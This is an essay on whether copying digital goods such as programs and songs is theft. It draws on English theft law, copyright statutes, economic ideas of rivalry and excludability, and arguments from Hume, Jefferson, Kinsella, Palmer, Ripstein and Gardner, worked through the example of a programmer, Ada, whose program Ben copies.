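# Is copying theft? Property in digital things that can be duplicated

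## What theft requires and what copying does

Whether copying is theft is a question in law, economics and moral philosophy. It concerns things such as songs, programs and data, which one person can duplicate without taking them away from anyone else. When a thief takes a bicycle, the owner no longer has it, but when someone copies a music file, the owner keeps the file and both can play it. Trade bodies for software and film have campaigned since the 1980s on the slogan that piracy is theft, and their opponents answer that a copier takes nothing. Both sides rely on the word "theft", which has a fairly exact legal meaning.

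### The elements of theft

Under section 1 of the *Theft Act 1968*, which applies in England and Wales, a thief is someone who "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another" and intends to deprive the other person of it permanently. Lawyers divide this into five elements, all of which a prosecutor must prove: dishonesty, appropriation, property, belonging to another, and the intention permanently to deprive. The thief need not want to profit, so a person who steals things to give them away is still a thief. The owner's loss need not be permanent either, because the last element concerns what the thief intended. Someone who takes a bicycle meaning to keep it has stolen it even if the police stop them at the end of the street.

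Copying fits three of these elements fairly easily. Under section 2, a taker is not dishonest if he believes that he has a legal right to the thing, that the owner would consent, or that no reasonable search would find the owner. Many copiers believe none of these things, and a taking can be dishonest even if the taker is willing to pay. Appropriation means "any assumption by a person of the rights of an owner", and someone who makes copies of a stranger's program and decides who gets them seems to do this. A thing belongs to another if that person possesses or controls it, or has a proprietary right in it.

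The first difficulty is whether the thing copied is property. Section 4 defines property widely, to include money, land (with exceptions), goods, "things in action" (rights that a person can enforce only by going to court, such as a debt) and "other intangible property". Judges have read limits into the word, even though a program might seem to fit this definition. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), a case about gold pieces in a video game, the judges doubted, without deciding the point, that anyone can steal intellectual property. They were firmer that nobody can steal pure information, by which they meant knowledge, and gave two reasons. Knowledge exists in a person's head whether or not it is recorded on paper or disk, and passing it from A to B does not deprive A of it. The second reason overlaps with the fifth element of theft, because it makes whether a thing is property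 depend partly on whether its owner can lose it.

Copying differs from theft most obviously on the requirement of an intention permanently to deprive, though section 6 of the *Theft Act 1968* stretches that requirement. A person who does not mean the owner to lose the thing itself still counts as having the intention if he means to treat it as his own to dispose of, regardless of the owner's rights. Borrowing can also count, if its length and circumstances make it equivalent to an outright taking. A prosecutor might use this section to argue that someone who posts another person's program online is disposing of it as if it were his, but would have to explain what has been disposed of. The copier has not disposed of the disk, and the owner still has the program and can still run it. The owner has lost exclusivity, the position of being the only one who has the program. Much of the dispute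 about copying depends on whether exclusivity is itself something that one person can own and another can take.

### Works and copies

Words like "song", "program" and "novel" can refer to either a work or a copy. The work is the pattern, and a copy is one instance of that pattern on some medium, such as a disk, a page or a phone's memory. Philosophers draw the same distinction more generally between types and tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* illustrates it with "Hey Jude", one abstract song with many performances. Destroying every vinyl record of "Hey Jude" in one shop would not damage the song itself.

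The distinction is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property*, Roman jurists already discussed the ownership of a painting separately from the ownership of the table on which it appeared. Modern copyright law depends on it. Under section 202 of the American copyright statute, *Ownership of copyright as distinct from ownership of material object*, selling the object does not hand over the copyright. Someone who buys a novel may therefore read it, lend it to a friend, sell it second-hand or burn it, but may not print more. The novelist, for her part, cannot stop the second-hand sale. (Many online sellers get around this by licensing copies instead of selling them.)

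Taking a copy is ordinary theft if the thief takes the disk it is stored on, but the work itself is intangible and cannot be carried away.

### Rivalrous and excludable goods

Economists call a thing rivalrous if one person's use of it prevents or reduces another's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Sally cannot eat a grain of rice that Bob has eaten, but her enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony takes nothing from his. A thing is excludable if others can in practice be kept from using it, by locks, secrecy, technology or law. The two properties vary separately, so there are four combinations.

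| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | A bicycle | A film in a cinema |
| Non-excludable | Fish in the open sea | National defence |

A program belongs in the right-hand column, but its row is less settled. The economist Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated rivalry as a purely technological matter and excludability as the product of both technology and law, and program code was one of his examples. Encryption or a legal ban on copying can make code excludable, but neither makes it rivalrous. When the encryption fails and nobody enforces the ban, the program moves from the cinema's cell to that of national defence. Radio has moved the other way. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a broadcast, but digital technology now lets broadcasters shut out people who have not paid. Even land is excludable mostly because the owner has the right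 to have strangers removed and the state is ready to enforce it, since people can climb any fence.

Calling a program non-rivalrous is an idealisation, as Romer granted, because every program is stored on something like a disk, and two people cannot both carry off the same disk. But he replied that replicating a design costs next to nothing compared with creating it. The ability to add is different, he argued, because it is tied to a human body, which can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. The Court of Appeal took a similar view of data, reasoning that one person's use of code does not stop another from using it.

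Being able to exclude people differs from having a right to exclude them. If an owner has a right to exclude, others must not use the thing without permission, even if their use does no harm. A cook with a secret recipe may be able to keep others from using it without having much of a right to exclude them. A songwriter whose song is all over the internet has that right but can do very little to stop people from using the song.

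### What the law of copying forbids

Intellectual property is the collective name for legal rights over copying or using works, inventions, secrets and marks. Copyright forbids anyone to copy a work, distribute it, perform it in public or adapt it without the owner's licence, and under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* copying includes storing the work electronically. A patent forbids anyone to make, sell, use, import or keep an invention without the patent holder's consent, as section 60 of the Patents Act 1977, *Meaning of infringement*, sets out. Trade secret law forbids people to acquire, use or disclose a valuable secret in breach of confidence, a rule that the *Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018* put into statutory form. (Trademark law, which protects the names and symbols under which firms sell their goods, has less to do with duplication.)

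These rights differ in how they treat someone who has copied nothing. If two poets happen to write the same poem, each can hold copyright in it, and a firm may use a rival's secret formula if it works the formula out through its own research. But a patent binds even a person who invents the same machine independently. Copyright is therefore strictly a right against copying, while a patent is closer to a right over the idea itself.

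### Ada and Ben

Ada writes a program and sells it for £50. She keeps the program on a single disk with its source code, the human-readable text that her customers never see. Ben could do one of four things without her permission. He could take the disk. He could copy it and leave it where it was. He could copy it and then wipe the original. Or he could copy it, leave the original intact, and publish the program for anyone to download.

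| What Ben does | The thing | Its use | A possible sale | Control | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the only disk | Lost | Lost | Lost, as she has nothing left to sell | Lost | Lost to Ben |
| Copies the disk and leaves it | Kept | Kept | Lost only if Ben would have paid | Partly lost | Lost to Ben |
| Copies it and wipes the original | A blank disk remains | Lost | Lost, as she has nothing left to sell | Lost | Lost to Ben |
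| Copies it and publishes it | Kept | Kept | Lost wherever a downloader would have paid | Lost | Lost to everyone |

Taking the disk is plainly theft, though Ada minds losing it mainly because of its contents. The other three cases separate losses that happen together when someone takes a bicycle.

If Ben copies the disk and leaves it, Ada has suffered no deprivation (the loss of a thing or of its use). She can still run the program, fix it and sell it. Whether she has lost £50 depends on whether Ben would have bought the program if he couldn't copy it. If he wouldn't have, she is no poorer today. Either way, she has lost some control and secrecy, because Ben can now give copies to others and read her source code, and she may never find out.

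Copying Ada's program and then wiping the original affects her in almost the same way as taking the disk. A computer moves a file from one drive to another like this, by copying it and deleting the original. Ada loses her program completely, but because Ben has carried off no object of hers, this is not obviously theft. In cases like this, English judges used to turn to a different offence, treating hacking as criminal damage to the magnetic particles on a disk. The Court of Appeal recounts that Parliament effectively reversed this approach when it introduced the offences now in the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

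If someone publishes the program instead, Ada keeps the disk and can still use the program in every way she could before, but she can lose most of her income. She also permanently loses control over the program, because she cannot call back copies from strangers.

### Three questions and five positions

Arguments about Ben tend to conflate whether copying is theft, whether it is wrong, and whether it should be a crime. The question of theft is itself both legal (does Ben's act satisfy the five elements?) and moral (does he wrong Ada in the same way as a man who takes her bicycle?). Answering no to the legal question does not settle the moral one, since Parliament draws the boundaries of the offence partly for convenience. Under the *Theft Act 1968*, for instance, a walker who picks wild mushrooms on someone else's land does not steal them unless he picks them for reward or to sell. That exemption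 does not make the landowner's view morally irrelevant.

Copying can also be wrong, or even criminal, without being theft. If Ben copies the program for his own private use, he infringes Ada's copyright and she can sue him, but he does not commit any of the offences in section 107 of the 1988 Act. If he publishes it, knowing that he is infringing and that Ada will lose money, he commits an offence under that section. Loss there includes "not getting what one might get", so the sales she might have made are enough. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with seven for theft under the Theft Act, so Ben risks a longer sentence for publishing Ada's program than for stealing her disk. A prosecutor who charges him with the publication need not prove that he meant to deprive her of anything she already had.

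Nobody seriously disputes that Ben steals when he takes the disk. There are five main positions on the copy he makes. The first is that property exists to settle conflicts over scarce things, so it does not apply to a pattern that everyone can use at once. The second is that ownership is fundamentally a right to exclude, which Ben violates even if his copying leaves Ada no worse off. The third, which descends from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, is that people own what they make by their own labour, so Ada owns the program as well as the disk. The fourth, more practical position is that rights over copying are a bargain in which the public accepts temporary limits on copying in order to get works made, so what Ben owes Ada depends on which limits are needed for that purpose. The fifth is that Ben wrongs Ada by copying the program but does not steal it, because she still has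 it.

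## The view that property has no place where nothing is scarce

On the first of the five positions, which confines property to scarce things, Ben does nothing wrong by copying as such.

### Abundance in Hume and Jefferson

The argument goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a world where nature gave people everything they could want without their having to work for it. He thought kindness and friendship would flourish there, but nobody would ever have dreamed of "the cautious, jealous virtue of justice", by which he chiefly meant respect for property. Calling a thing mine would be pointless if, when somebody seized it, "I need but stretch out my hand" to get another as good. Hume thought ordinary practice supported this. People leave air and water in common, and where land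 is plentiful but water is scarce, they may own the water and not the land. He thought extreme want also suspends property rights, since shipwreck survivors may grab whatever will save them, whoever owned it.

Hume was not discussing copying, and other parts of the same section give copiers less support. He thought property necessary because nature gives us few things freely and we get the rest by labour and industry. He also thought it obvious that whatever a person makes or improves "ought, for ever, to be secured to him", so as to encourage industry. Copies of a program can be as plentiful as air, but someone has to write the program first.

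Thomas Jefferson, an inventor and the first American patent examiner, applied the point to ideas. In *Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of 13 August 1813, he wrote that a person can keep an idea to himself, but that once he reveals it everyone has it and cannot get rid of it. Nobody has less of it because others have all of it, just as someone who lights his taper (a thin candle) from Jefferson's "receives light without darkening me". He concluded that inventions "cannot, in nature, be a subject of property".

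By "in nature", Jefferson meant that there is no natural right to inventions, which left legislatures free to create a legal one. He thought much the same about land. Nobody has a natural right to an acre of it, he wrote, and stable ownership is a gift of society's laws. Society could likewise give inventors an exclusive right to the profits of their ideas, as an encouragement, or decline to, and nobody would have grounds for complaint either way. Jefferson doubted that the encouragement did much, since countries without patents seemed to him as inventive as England.

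### The modern argument

Two American libertarians, Tom Palmer and the patent lawyer Stephan Kinsella, went further and concluded that patents and copyright are unjust. Kinsella (2022) recalls in *Against Intellectual Property After Twenty Years* that he set out to find a better defence of these rights than other libertarians had managed, and gave up when every argument he tried failed. The main statements of the case are Palmer's *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?* (1990) and Kinsella's *Against Intellectual Property*, first published in 2001. Both make roughly the following argument.

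1. Property rights exist to prevent conflict over things that people cannot all use at once.
2. A property right is legitimate only where there is such a conflict to prevent.
3. When someone copies a work, its maker can go on using it, so copying creates no conflict over the work.
4. Therefore nobody can legitimately own a work.
5. Rights over works restrict what other people may do with their own paper, computers and bodies.
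6. Such a restriction is unjust unless those people have agreed to it or have invaded someone's property.
7. Therefore copyright and patents are unjust as well as unnecessary.

Palmer starts from conflict. The scarcest thing anyone has, he argues, is a body, which other people might want to use for their own purposes. A king could own everybody's body, or one class could own another's, or everyone could own everyone's in common. The economist Thomas Schelling had found that people who have to coordinate tend to settle on whichever solution stands out, and Palmer thinks that here it is each person owning his or her own body. Ownership of physical things develops from this self-ownership. Palmer calls the result "justice-as-order", meaning rules that let strangers pursue different ends without fighting over resources, rather than rules designed to maximise some total such as wealth. Two people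 can sing the same song without conflict, so the rules need not assign it to either of them.

Kinsella (2026), in *The Problem with Intellectual Property*, now prefers to call the things that people can own "conflictable". Two cooks can follow the same recipe at the same time, but they cannot both use the same eggs. Kinsella argues that people need both means and the knowledge of how to use them in order to act, but can come into conflict only over the means. He concludes that infringing copyright is not theft, because an infringer breaks a rule that the state has made up and takes nothing from anyone.

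A thought experiment gives this conclusion much of its appeal. Mises Wire's *What's Wrong with Theft?* considers whether we object to a bicycle theft because the thief now has a bicycle or because the owner doesn't. If I could look at your car from a distance, blink, and have another just like it, you would still have yours, and it would be odd to accuse me of stealing it. In an earlier example of Kinsella's, the owner of a stolen lawnmower can instantly conjure a new one, which is closer to Hume's example of the outstretched hand. Copying a file is more like duplicating the car, since the copier never touches the original.

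The example shows that duplicating a car is not stealing that car. But the only person who might complain in it is an owner who just drives the car. Patent law gives her no complaint either, since the right to object to a duplicate belongs to whoever holds the patent on the car, not to the owner of the one that was copied. Suppose instead that an engineer spent ten years designing the car and planned to live by selling it, and that a crowd duplicates the first one by blinking as it leaves the factory. She still has her car, but no one needs to buy one from her. People disagree about whether the crowd has wronged her, and the example does not address that question.

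### Whether property is only for preventing conflict

The first two premises, that property exists to prevent conflict and is legitimate only for that purpose, face the objection that people value some objects individually and would not accept replacements. Lester, in *Against Against Intellectual Property*, a libertarian's reply to Kinsella, points out that even in a Garden of Eden someone might treasure the locket her lover gave her and refuse an identical one from the tree. Faraci (2014), in *Do Property Rights Presuppose Scarcity?*, makes the point more generally. Oxygen is abundant, although only one person can breathe a given molecule at a time, and nobody cares which molecules they breathe. People do care about particular chairs and houses. If someone owns a chair because he put his labour into it, as Locke thought, or because it expresses his personality, as Hegel thought, then taking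 it wrongs him however many other chairs there are. Hume could dismiss this objection because he did not believe in natural rights of that kind. Faraci observes that many who borrow Hume's argument do believe in natural rights, and so need another way to defend it.

Kinsella's side can answer the objection by applying the first premise to particular things rather than kinds of thing. The locket is then conflictable even in Eden, because only one person can wear that locket at a time. Kinsella would have to withdraw his claim that taking a replaceable lawnmower is not theft, but he has good reason to do so anyway. Faraci remarks that if abundance abolished property, a man with a hamburger shop would stop owning his stock as soon as someone switched on a machine that made unlimited free hamburgers. The revised premise supports Ada's ownership of her disk but not of the program, because Ben's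 copying leaves her particular copy where it was.

Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American abolitionist who wanted authors to own their ideas permanently, challenged the premises in another way. If people should be free to use anything they can use without interfering with one another, he argued, then neighbours should be free to use a hammer whenever its owner puts it down, and a canal should be open to as many boats as fit. Palmer answers that uses of a hammer can conflict even if they don't at the moment. The owner may want it back tonight, whereas Ada can always use her program, however many people have copied it. Palmer adds that keeping a thing idle, perhaps to wait for a better price, is as legitimate a use as any other. This second answer is riskier for him, because if withholding a hammer counts as using it, an author might reply that withholding a manuscript is also a use,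 and one that copying makes impossible.

Property may also have more than one purpose. Faraci notes that the American constitution allows copyright in order to promote progress, a purpose that has nothing to do with preventing fights. Kinsella replies that good results cannot justify taking what belongs to someone, any more than they would justify forcibly transplanting one of a sighted man's eyes into a blind man. But this reply assumes that copyright takes something that already belongs to copiers, which the fifth and sixth premises are meant to establish.

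### Whether works are scarce

Philosophers have most directly attacked the third premise, that copying a work creates no conflict over it. Himma (2005), in *Abundance, Rights, and Interests*, argues that scarcity does not settle the matter, and begins by denying that works are abundant. There may be infinitely many possible novels, but readers can enjoy only the ones that somebody has written. Mathematicians took centuries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. People want more novels and knowledge than exist, and they can get more only if someone spends hours of a limited life producing them.

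Kinsella replies that he means "scarce" in the economist's sense of rivalrous, and that he would now choose another word to avoid the confusion. Palmer gave a fuller answer fifteen years before Himma wrote. He calls a thing statically scarce if the existing one cannot serve everybody, and dynamically scarce if making more takes resources. Bicycles are scarce in both senses and songs only in the second. Dynamic scarcity matters when we ask how to encourage people to create more songs, but whether people might fight over a song depends on static scarcity. I think Palmer is right, because although Ada's evenings were scarce and belonged to her, Ben did not take any of them.

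Himma's other objection is stronger. Even if everyone could use Ada's program at once, it doesn't follow that everyone is entitled to, because non-rivalry is a feature of the work and doesn't account for the interests of the people involved. A person might have a right to information she needs to survive, but most films and songs are not like that, and their makers have interests too. Himma adds that if non-rivalry were enough to give the public a claim, the public could compel a songwriter to hand over a song she had never performed.

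But Palmer and Kinsella need not claim a right to the songwriter's unperformed song. They can say that nobody may search her drawers, and that nobody needs her permission to sing what they have already heard. In their view, the burden of proof lies with those who want to use force to stop the singing. Himma tries to meet it by arguing that each person's time is valuable in itself, because a life consists of it, and that one way to respect people's time is to let them control what they spent it making. But a rival who writes a better program can also make Ada's years of work worthless, and nobody thinks he wrongs her. Himma needs a reason why copying disrespects her time and competition does not, and defenders of the idea that makers own what they make try to supply one.

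Even if works are non-rivalrous, some things around them, such as customers and readers' attention, are rivalrous. Lester imagines owning a machine that makes widgets from air and light. While he is away, someone else uses it to make as many widgets as he did and gets to the market first. Lester still has his machine and his widgets, but he made the widgets only to sell, and the customers have gone. The story is a flawed defence of copyright because Kinsella can condemn the intruder simply for using the machine without permission. The only other harm is the loss of customers, which a rival with his own machine could also cause. Mises Wire concludes that owners have rights in the physical integrity of their things but not in their value. Attention is an even weaker basis for an author's claim, because a reader who spends the evening with one novel instead of another wrongs nobody.

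Secrecy is a harder case for them. Only one person can have sole possession of Ada's source code, so exclusivity is itself rivalrous. Kinsella complains that copyright creates the scarcity that is supposed to justify it, but Ada's secret was scarce before any law protected it because, as Jefferson described, she kept it to herself. Lester goes further and counts owning a work as one of its uses, which two people with separate claims to sole control cannot both enjoy. This test is too broad, because it would make air rivalrous too, since nobody can have sole control of air while everyone else breathes it. What counts as rivalry is itself disputed, and Stern's *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry* challenges the usual view that works lack it. But one can reject Lester's test and still think that Ada loses something real when her secret gets out. Palmer seems to agree, because he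 accepts trade secret law, which he bases on contract and confidence, while Kinsella wants to abolish it along with other intellectual property law.

### Other people's paper and computers

The argument so far would show only that copyright is unnecessary. Kinsella argues that it is also unjust, because an author can forbid strangers to write certain words on their own paper with their own ink, and so gains partial control over everyone's paper. In his 2026 chapter, Kinsella compares this to a negative servitude, a right to veto certain uses of somebody else's land. Neighbours often agree to such vetoes, for example by promising not to build above a certain height, but copyright binds people who never agreed to it. Palmer gives the example of a dance, whose owner may use force to stop other people from moving their own bodies through the same steps.

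One reply is that all property rights limit what other people may do with their own things. Your right not to be shot limits what I may do with my gun. Kinsella answers that property rights limit actions and not other property, since I may not shoot you with a stolen gun either, and that these limits are just because they prevent invasions of what belongs to someone. In his view a copier invades nothing, and calling copying an invasion of the author's property assumes what is in dispute. Lester responds that if Ada does own the program, stopping Ben from copying it is no more a claim to own his computer than keeping him off her land is a claim to own his legs. Lester's argument seems stronger to me. The complaint about paper and ink gives someone who believes that works can be property no independent reason to change their mind, so the case against copyright depends on the earlier premises.

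Palmer's point about how far rights over patterns reach does not depend on them. If I own a computer, you cannot use that computer, but you can buy another, use an abacus or count on your fingers. If I owned the abacus as an invention, nobody could make one from their own wood without asking me. This difference is a good reason to keep rights over patterns narrow. It is a stronger objection to patents than to copyright, since only patents bind people who have copied nothing. The argument applies only to patterns. One person could own Faraci's hamburger machine and its endless pile of hamburgers without restricting what anybody else did in their own kitchen.

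### What Ben has done wrong

Taking the disk is theft on this view too, because only one person can have it. If Ben copies the disk and leaves it, whether he wrongs Ada depends on how he got access to it. Kinsella regards any use of another person's things without consent as a trespass, so Ben wrongs Ada by breaking into her office and switching on her computer. Using the computer to play cards would wrong her just as much. If he copies the program from a customer's computer with the customer's permission, he does nothing wrong.

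Ada might make her customers promise not to copy. Kinsella and Palmer both accept contracts, and a customer who breaks that promise wrongs her. But Ben promised nothing. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard offered an argument meant to cover people like Ben. He thought an inventor could sell every right in a mousetrap except the right to copy it, so that no later owner, and nobody who merely saw it, could have that right. Kinsella objects that a person who sees a mousetrap can build one just by knowing how it works, without having any title to it. Palmer asks whether an author could also hold back the right to remember a book, and sue readers who recalled the hero's name.

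If Ben copies Ada's program and wipes the original, the wiping is wrong on this view. Kinsella holds that information is always an arrangement of some physical thing, and that whoever owns the thing is entitled to have others leave it alone. Ben therefore violates Ada's rights if he rearranges her disk, but not if he arranges his own in the same way. It is less clear what he owes her for the wiping. A blank disk is worth a few pounds, but her program may have taken years to write, and these writers deny that owners have rights in the value of their things. A defender could answer that Ben must compensate her for all the consequences of interfering with her disk, including the loss of the program.

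The view departs furthest from the law on publishing. Palmer imagines a chemist at Coca-Cola who prints the company's secret formula on leaflets and drops them over New York. The company could sue the chemist and any accomplices, but not the people who picked up the leaflets and started making cola. Similarly, if Ben had promised to keep Ada's source code confidential, she could sue him for breaking his word, but everyone who downloaded the program could keep it and sell copies in competition with her.

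## The view that copying breaks an owner's right to exclude

Kinsella and Palmer see no wrong in copying as such, because Ada can still do everything with her program that she could do before. Other writers disagree because they think owning a thing means being the person who decides who may use it. In their view, anyone who uses it without permission wrongs the owner, even if she loses nothing and never finds out.

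### Harmless trespass

Judges have long applied this idea to land. In *Dougherty v Stepp* (1835), a North Carolina case in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man entered someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, which he claimed as his. He marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge told the jury that he had not trespassed, but the appeal court held that he had. Damage to the land may affect how much a trespasser pays, but every unauthorised entry is a trespass.

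Courts can punish a violation of the right to exclude even when the owner has proved no loss. In a Wisconsin case that Klerman sets for law students in *The Right to Exclude*, a company called Steenberg Homes wanted to haul a mobile home across a field belonging to Lois and Harvey Jacque, a retired farming couple. The only other route was a private road under as much as seven feet of snow. The Jacques refused, and when the assistant manager offered to pay, Mr Jacque said that it was not a question of money. The company's workers cut a path through the snow and crossed anyway. The jury awarded the Jacques a nominal $1, as they had proved no loss, and $100,000 to punish the company. The trial judge struck out the $100,000, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court reinstated it in 1997. The court reasoned that landowners and society both have an interest in deterring deliberate trespass, whether or not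 anyone can measure the harm.

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the Canadian legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a purer example. While you are out, he lets himself into your home without damaging the locks. He lays his own sheets over yours, puts on a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and naps in your bed. He is too light to wear out the mattress, and he leaves everything clean.

Ripstein used this example to argue against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Most liberals would want the law to forbid the nap, he argues, yet it harms nobody. He would replace Mill's principle with a "sovereignty principle", under which the law may restrict what people do only to keep them independent of one another. The napper wrongs you by deciding how your bed is used that afternoon, which is your decision to make.

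One defence of Mill's principle is that naps would do harm if enough people took them, just as many small discharges can pollute a river. Ripstein replies that each discharge contributes a little to the pollution, whereas a nap is objectionable by itself. The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute suggested instead that the state may forbid a harmless act if leaving it lawful would do harm. People would presumably sleep badly if careful strangers could legally enter their homes. Spena (2010) doubts this reply in *Harmless Rapes?*, which concerns a far graver wrong that can also leave no trace. He argues that a thousand harmless acts add up to no harm, and that Gardner and Shute offer no evidence that forbidding them reduces the harmful kind. He thinks Mill's principle can cover such cases if we understand harm more broadly. Whoever is right about Mill, the nap shows that Ben could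 have wronged Ada even if she lost nothing.

### Why an owner's word should be final

In *Property and Sovereignty*, Ripstein describes ownership as a kind of authority, because owners get to tell other people what to do where their property is concerned. In *Private Wrongs* (2016), he argues that owners don't need good reasons to exercise this authority: "What you say goes simply because of your say-so." If you tell me to keep off your bed, I must, however silly your reason.

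Gardner replies in *Ripstein on Private Authority* that this leaves the owner's authority without a justification. When an owner forbids something, everyone else has a duty to obey, and the state may use force against people who don't. Gardner imagines someone who fills a beautiful garden with junk and orders away the people who want to clear it. If an official gave orders like that, we would expect an explanation of why anyone had to obey them.

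Gardner draws on Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better, by the reasons they already have, when they obey it than when they decide for themselves. Ripstein thinks this cannot apply to owners, because there is no fact, apart from the owner's wishes, about what others should do with her things. Gardner answers that some uses of property are plainly foolish, such as leaving all your cash in trust for your children with a gambling addict as the only trustee. Owners may still make such choices, he suggests, because a system that lets them choose leads to better use of things overall than the alternatives. He compares it to democracy, which we keep despite bad governments because other systems produce worse ones. On this view, a property system should be changed when it stops doing better than its rivals.

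An appeal to freedom does not improve the owner's case much, in Gardner's view. Her authority gives her more options and leaves everyone else with fewer, and he sees no reason to think that her freedom generally matters more than theirs. (If the owner is a company, he adds, its freedom has no distinct value at all, since it has no life of its own to live.)

Gardner was writing about property in general, but his argument has large consequences for copying. Somebody has to decide between two people who want the same field, but Ada and Ben can both use the program. A memo in Klerman's course materials on the economist Harold Demsetz's ideas helps show how much of the usual case for exclusion remains. In its example, ten villagers share a forest of a hundred trees. Anyone who fells a tree keeps all the money and bears only a tenth of the loss, so they fell too many. Anyone who replants pays the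 whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so they plant too few. Dividing the forest into private plots solves both problems. Copies do not use a program up, so copying has no equivalent of overfelling. It does have an equivalent of underplanting, because Ada bears the cost of writing the program while strangers share the benefit. On Gardner's approach, then, her authority over copies would depend largely on whether it gets programs written. People who see copyright as a bargain defend it on this ground, which supports a much weaker right than one that holds whatever the consequences.

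### Exclusion and the bundle of sticks

Ripstein's account is part of a wider dispute about what property is. In a textbook passage that Klerman assigns, the law professors Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith describe two schools of thought. One holds that the essential core of property is the right to exclude others from some thing, a view Merrill and Smith lean toward in their other work. The classic statement of this view comes from the eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone, who defined property as the "sole and despotic dominion" that a person claims over external things, to the exclusion of everyone else in the universe.

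Members of the rival school think property is a bundle of separate rights, or sticks. A landowner may have the right to live on her land, to sell it, to build a factory there and to keep walkers off. If the government bans factories, it removes one stick, but she still owns the land. On this theory, an owner can lose even the right to exclude. Swedish landowners must let walkers cross open country, but they still own their land. The legal realists, a movement of American scholars that began in the 1920s, used the bundle picture to attack the idea that the constitution protected property as a natural right against fundamental reform.

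The exclusion theory better explains what is wrong with the nap, and it gives Ada a strong claim if she owns her program. Merrill and Smith point out that a contract binds only the people who made it, while a property right binds everyone. Ben promised Ada nothing, so she needs a property right. But the theory does not settle whether a person can own a program. Merrill and Smith limit property to things worth managing by exclusion, and suggest that people traditionally left the oceans and the atmosphere unowned because marking out and enforcing shares in them was too difficult.

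Actual copyright also falls far short of Blackstone's dominion. Gordon (2009) notes in *Trespass-Copyright Parallels and the Harm-Benefit Distinction* that American authors cannot control private performances of their works, the resale of copies, or the use of the facts and ideas in them. Anyone may copy the works once the copyright expires. If a landowner had rights like these, strangers could hold private picnics on her field, and the field would pass to the public some decades after her death.

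None of this is a problem for a bundle theorist, who can say that the right to make copies is one right in the bundle and that legislators may give it to authors on whatever terms they like. If Ben takes Ada's disk, she cannot exercise any of her rights over it, but if he copies her program, he infringes one right and she can still exercise the others. A bundle theorist can therefore agree that copyright is property and still deny that infringing it is theft.

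### Exclusivity as the thing taken

People who think copying is literally theft need to identify something Ada had and no longer has. The best candidate is exclusivity. Ben ended it on purpose, and she can never be sure of getting it back, because he may have made other copies. If she owned that exclusivity, he has permanently deprived her of it.

One objection is that Ben has not gained what Ada lost. She lost exclusive control of the program, but he didn't gain it, because she still has a copy. His act therefore looks more like breaking a window than stealing one. This objection is not decisive, since a man who takes a bicycle and throws it into a canal has stolen it even though he didn't keep it.

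A more serious objection is that "exclusivity" can mean either the fact that nobody else has the program or the right that nobody else may have it without Ada's permission. Ben ended Ada's exclusivity in the first sense, but she did not own that. Suppose Cara writes a rival program from scratch, so that Ada is no longer the only person who can sell customers what they want. Cara has ended Ada's exclusive position deliberately and perhaps for good, and may cost her far more than Ben does. If that were enough for theft, every honest competitor would be a thief. Ben did violate Ada's right, but she still has it. She can sue him and forbid the next person to copy, just as the Jacques could still keep people off their field the day after the mobile home crossed it.

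A defender could reply that Ada's right to exclusivity holds only against copiers, which would clear Cara. But then what Ben did wrong has nothing to do with the lost exclusivity. If a dozen strangers already had pirated copies, Ada would have no exclusivity left for Ben to take, but she would still have the same complaint against him, that he used her program without permission, as the napper used your bed.

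The argument is strongest for secrets. If Ben publishes Ada's source code, it is no longer secret, and she loses the legal protection that depended on secrecy. This is one reason courts have found trade secrets a difficult case. But a rival who discovers Ada's method through his own research is legally free to use and publish it, and she loses just as much. If Ben wrongs her and the rival does not, the difference must be in how Ben got the code.

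### Whether theft harms the system of property

If the harm of theft did not lie in the owner's loss, Ben might be a thief even though Ada has lost nothing. The criminal lawyers A. P. Simester and G. R. Sullivan have proposed such an account, which Steel sets out and criticises in *The Harms and Wrongs of Stealing*. Simester and Sullivan argue that because property rights are now created by law, it would be circular to justify the law of theft by saying that thieves harm people's property rights. Instead, they argue that theft harms everyone by making the rules about who owns what less dependable, since people rely on those rules to plan their lives and trade. On their account, this is why it is a crime for a destitute person to take an old shirt that its owner was about to throw out, although the owner hardly loses by it. By the same reasoning, Ben would harm the public by making authors'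 rights a little less secure, whether or not he harmed Ada.

Steel objects that no single theft visibly harms the property system. He draws on a reply by Ripstein, who distinguishes harming a practice from breaking its rules. Cheating at chess breaks a rule, but the reason for forbidding it isn't that chess would otherwise collapse. Steel also thinks Simester and Sullivan's argument would make every breach of a property right a crime, however minor, since each would undermine the system in the same way. Both objections apply to copyright, which has survived decades of home taping and file-sharing. Mass copying might still damage it badly, but whether it does depends on how many people copy and what they would otherwise have bought, and Simester and Sullivan's argument was supposed to make that sort of evidence unnecessary.

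Steel explains theft by more specific dangers. English larceny began as a forcible taking, and he argues that anyone who takes an object from another person's possession still risks a fight if someone walks in. Embezzlers and fraudsters commit a different wrong by betraying someone's trust. On this account, Ben risks a fight if he copies Ada's disk in her office at night, and an employee of hers who copies it for him betrays her trust. If Ben downloads the program at home from a stranger, he neither risks a fight nor betrays anyone's trust.

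Simester and Sullivan also disagree with Steel about dishonesty. They would drop it from the definition of theft, because a defendant who pleads that ordinary people would not call him dishonest is asking the court to let morality override the owner's rights. Steel thinks dishonesty separates a thief from someone who merely owes compensation. The disagreement matters more for copying than for stealing bicycles, because many people who would never take a bicycle have copied a song.

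### Copying as trespass

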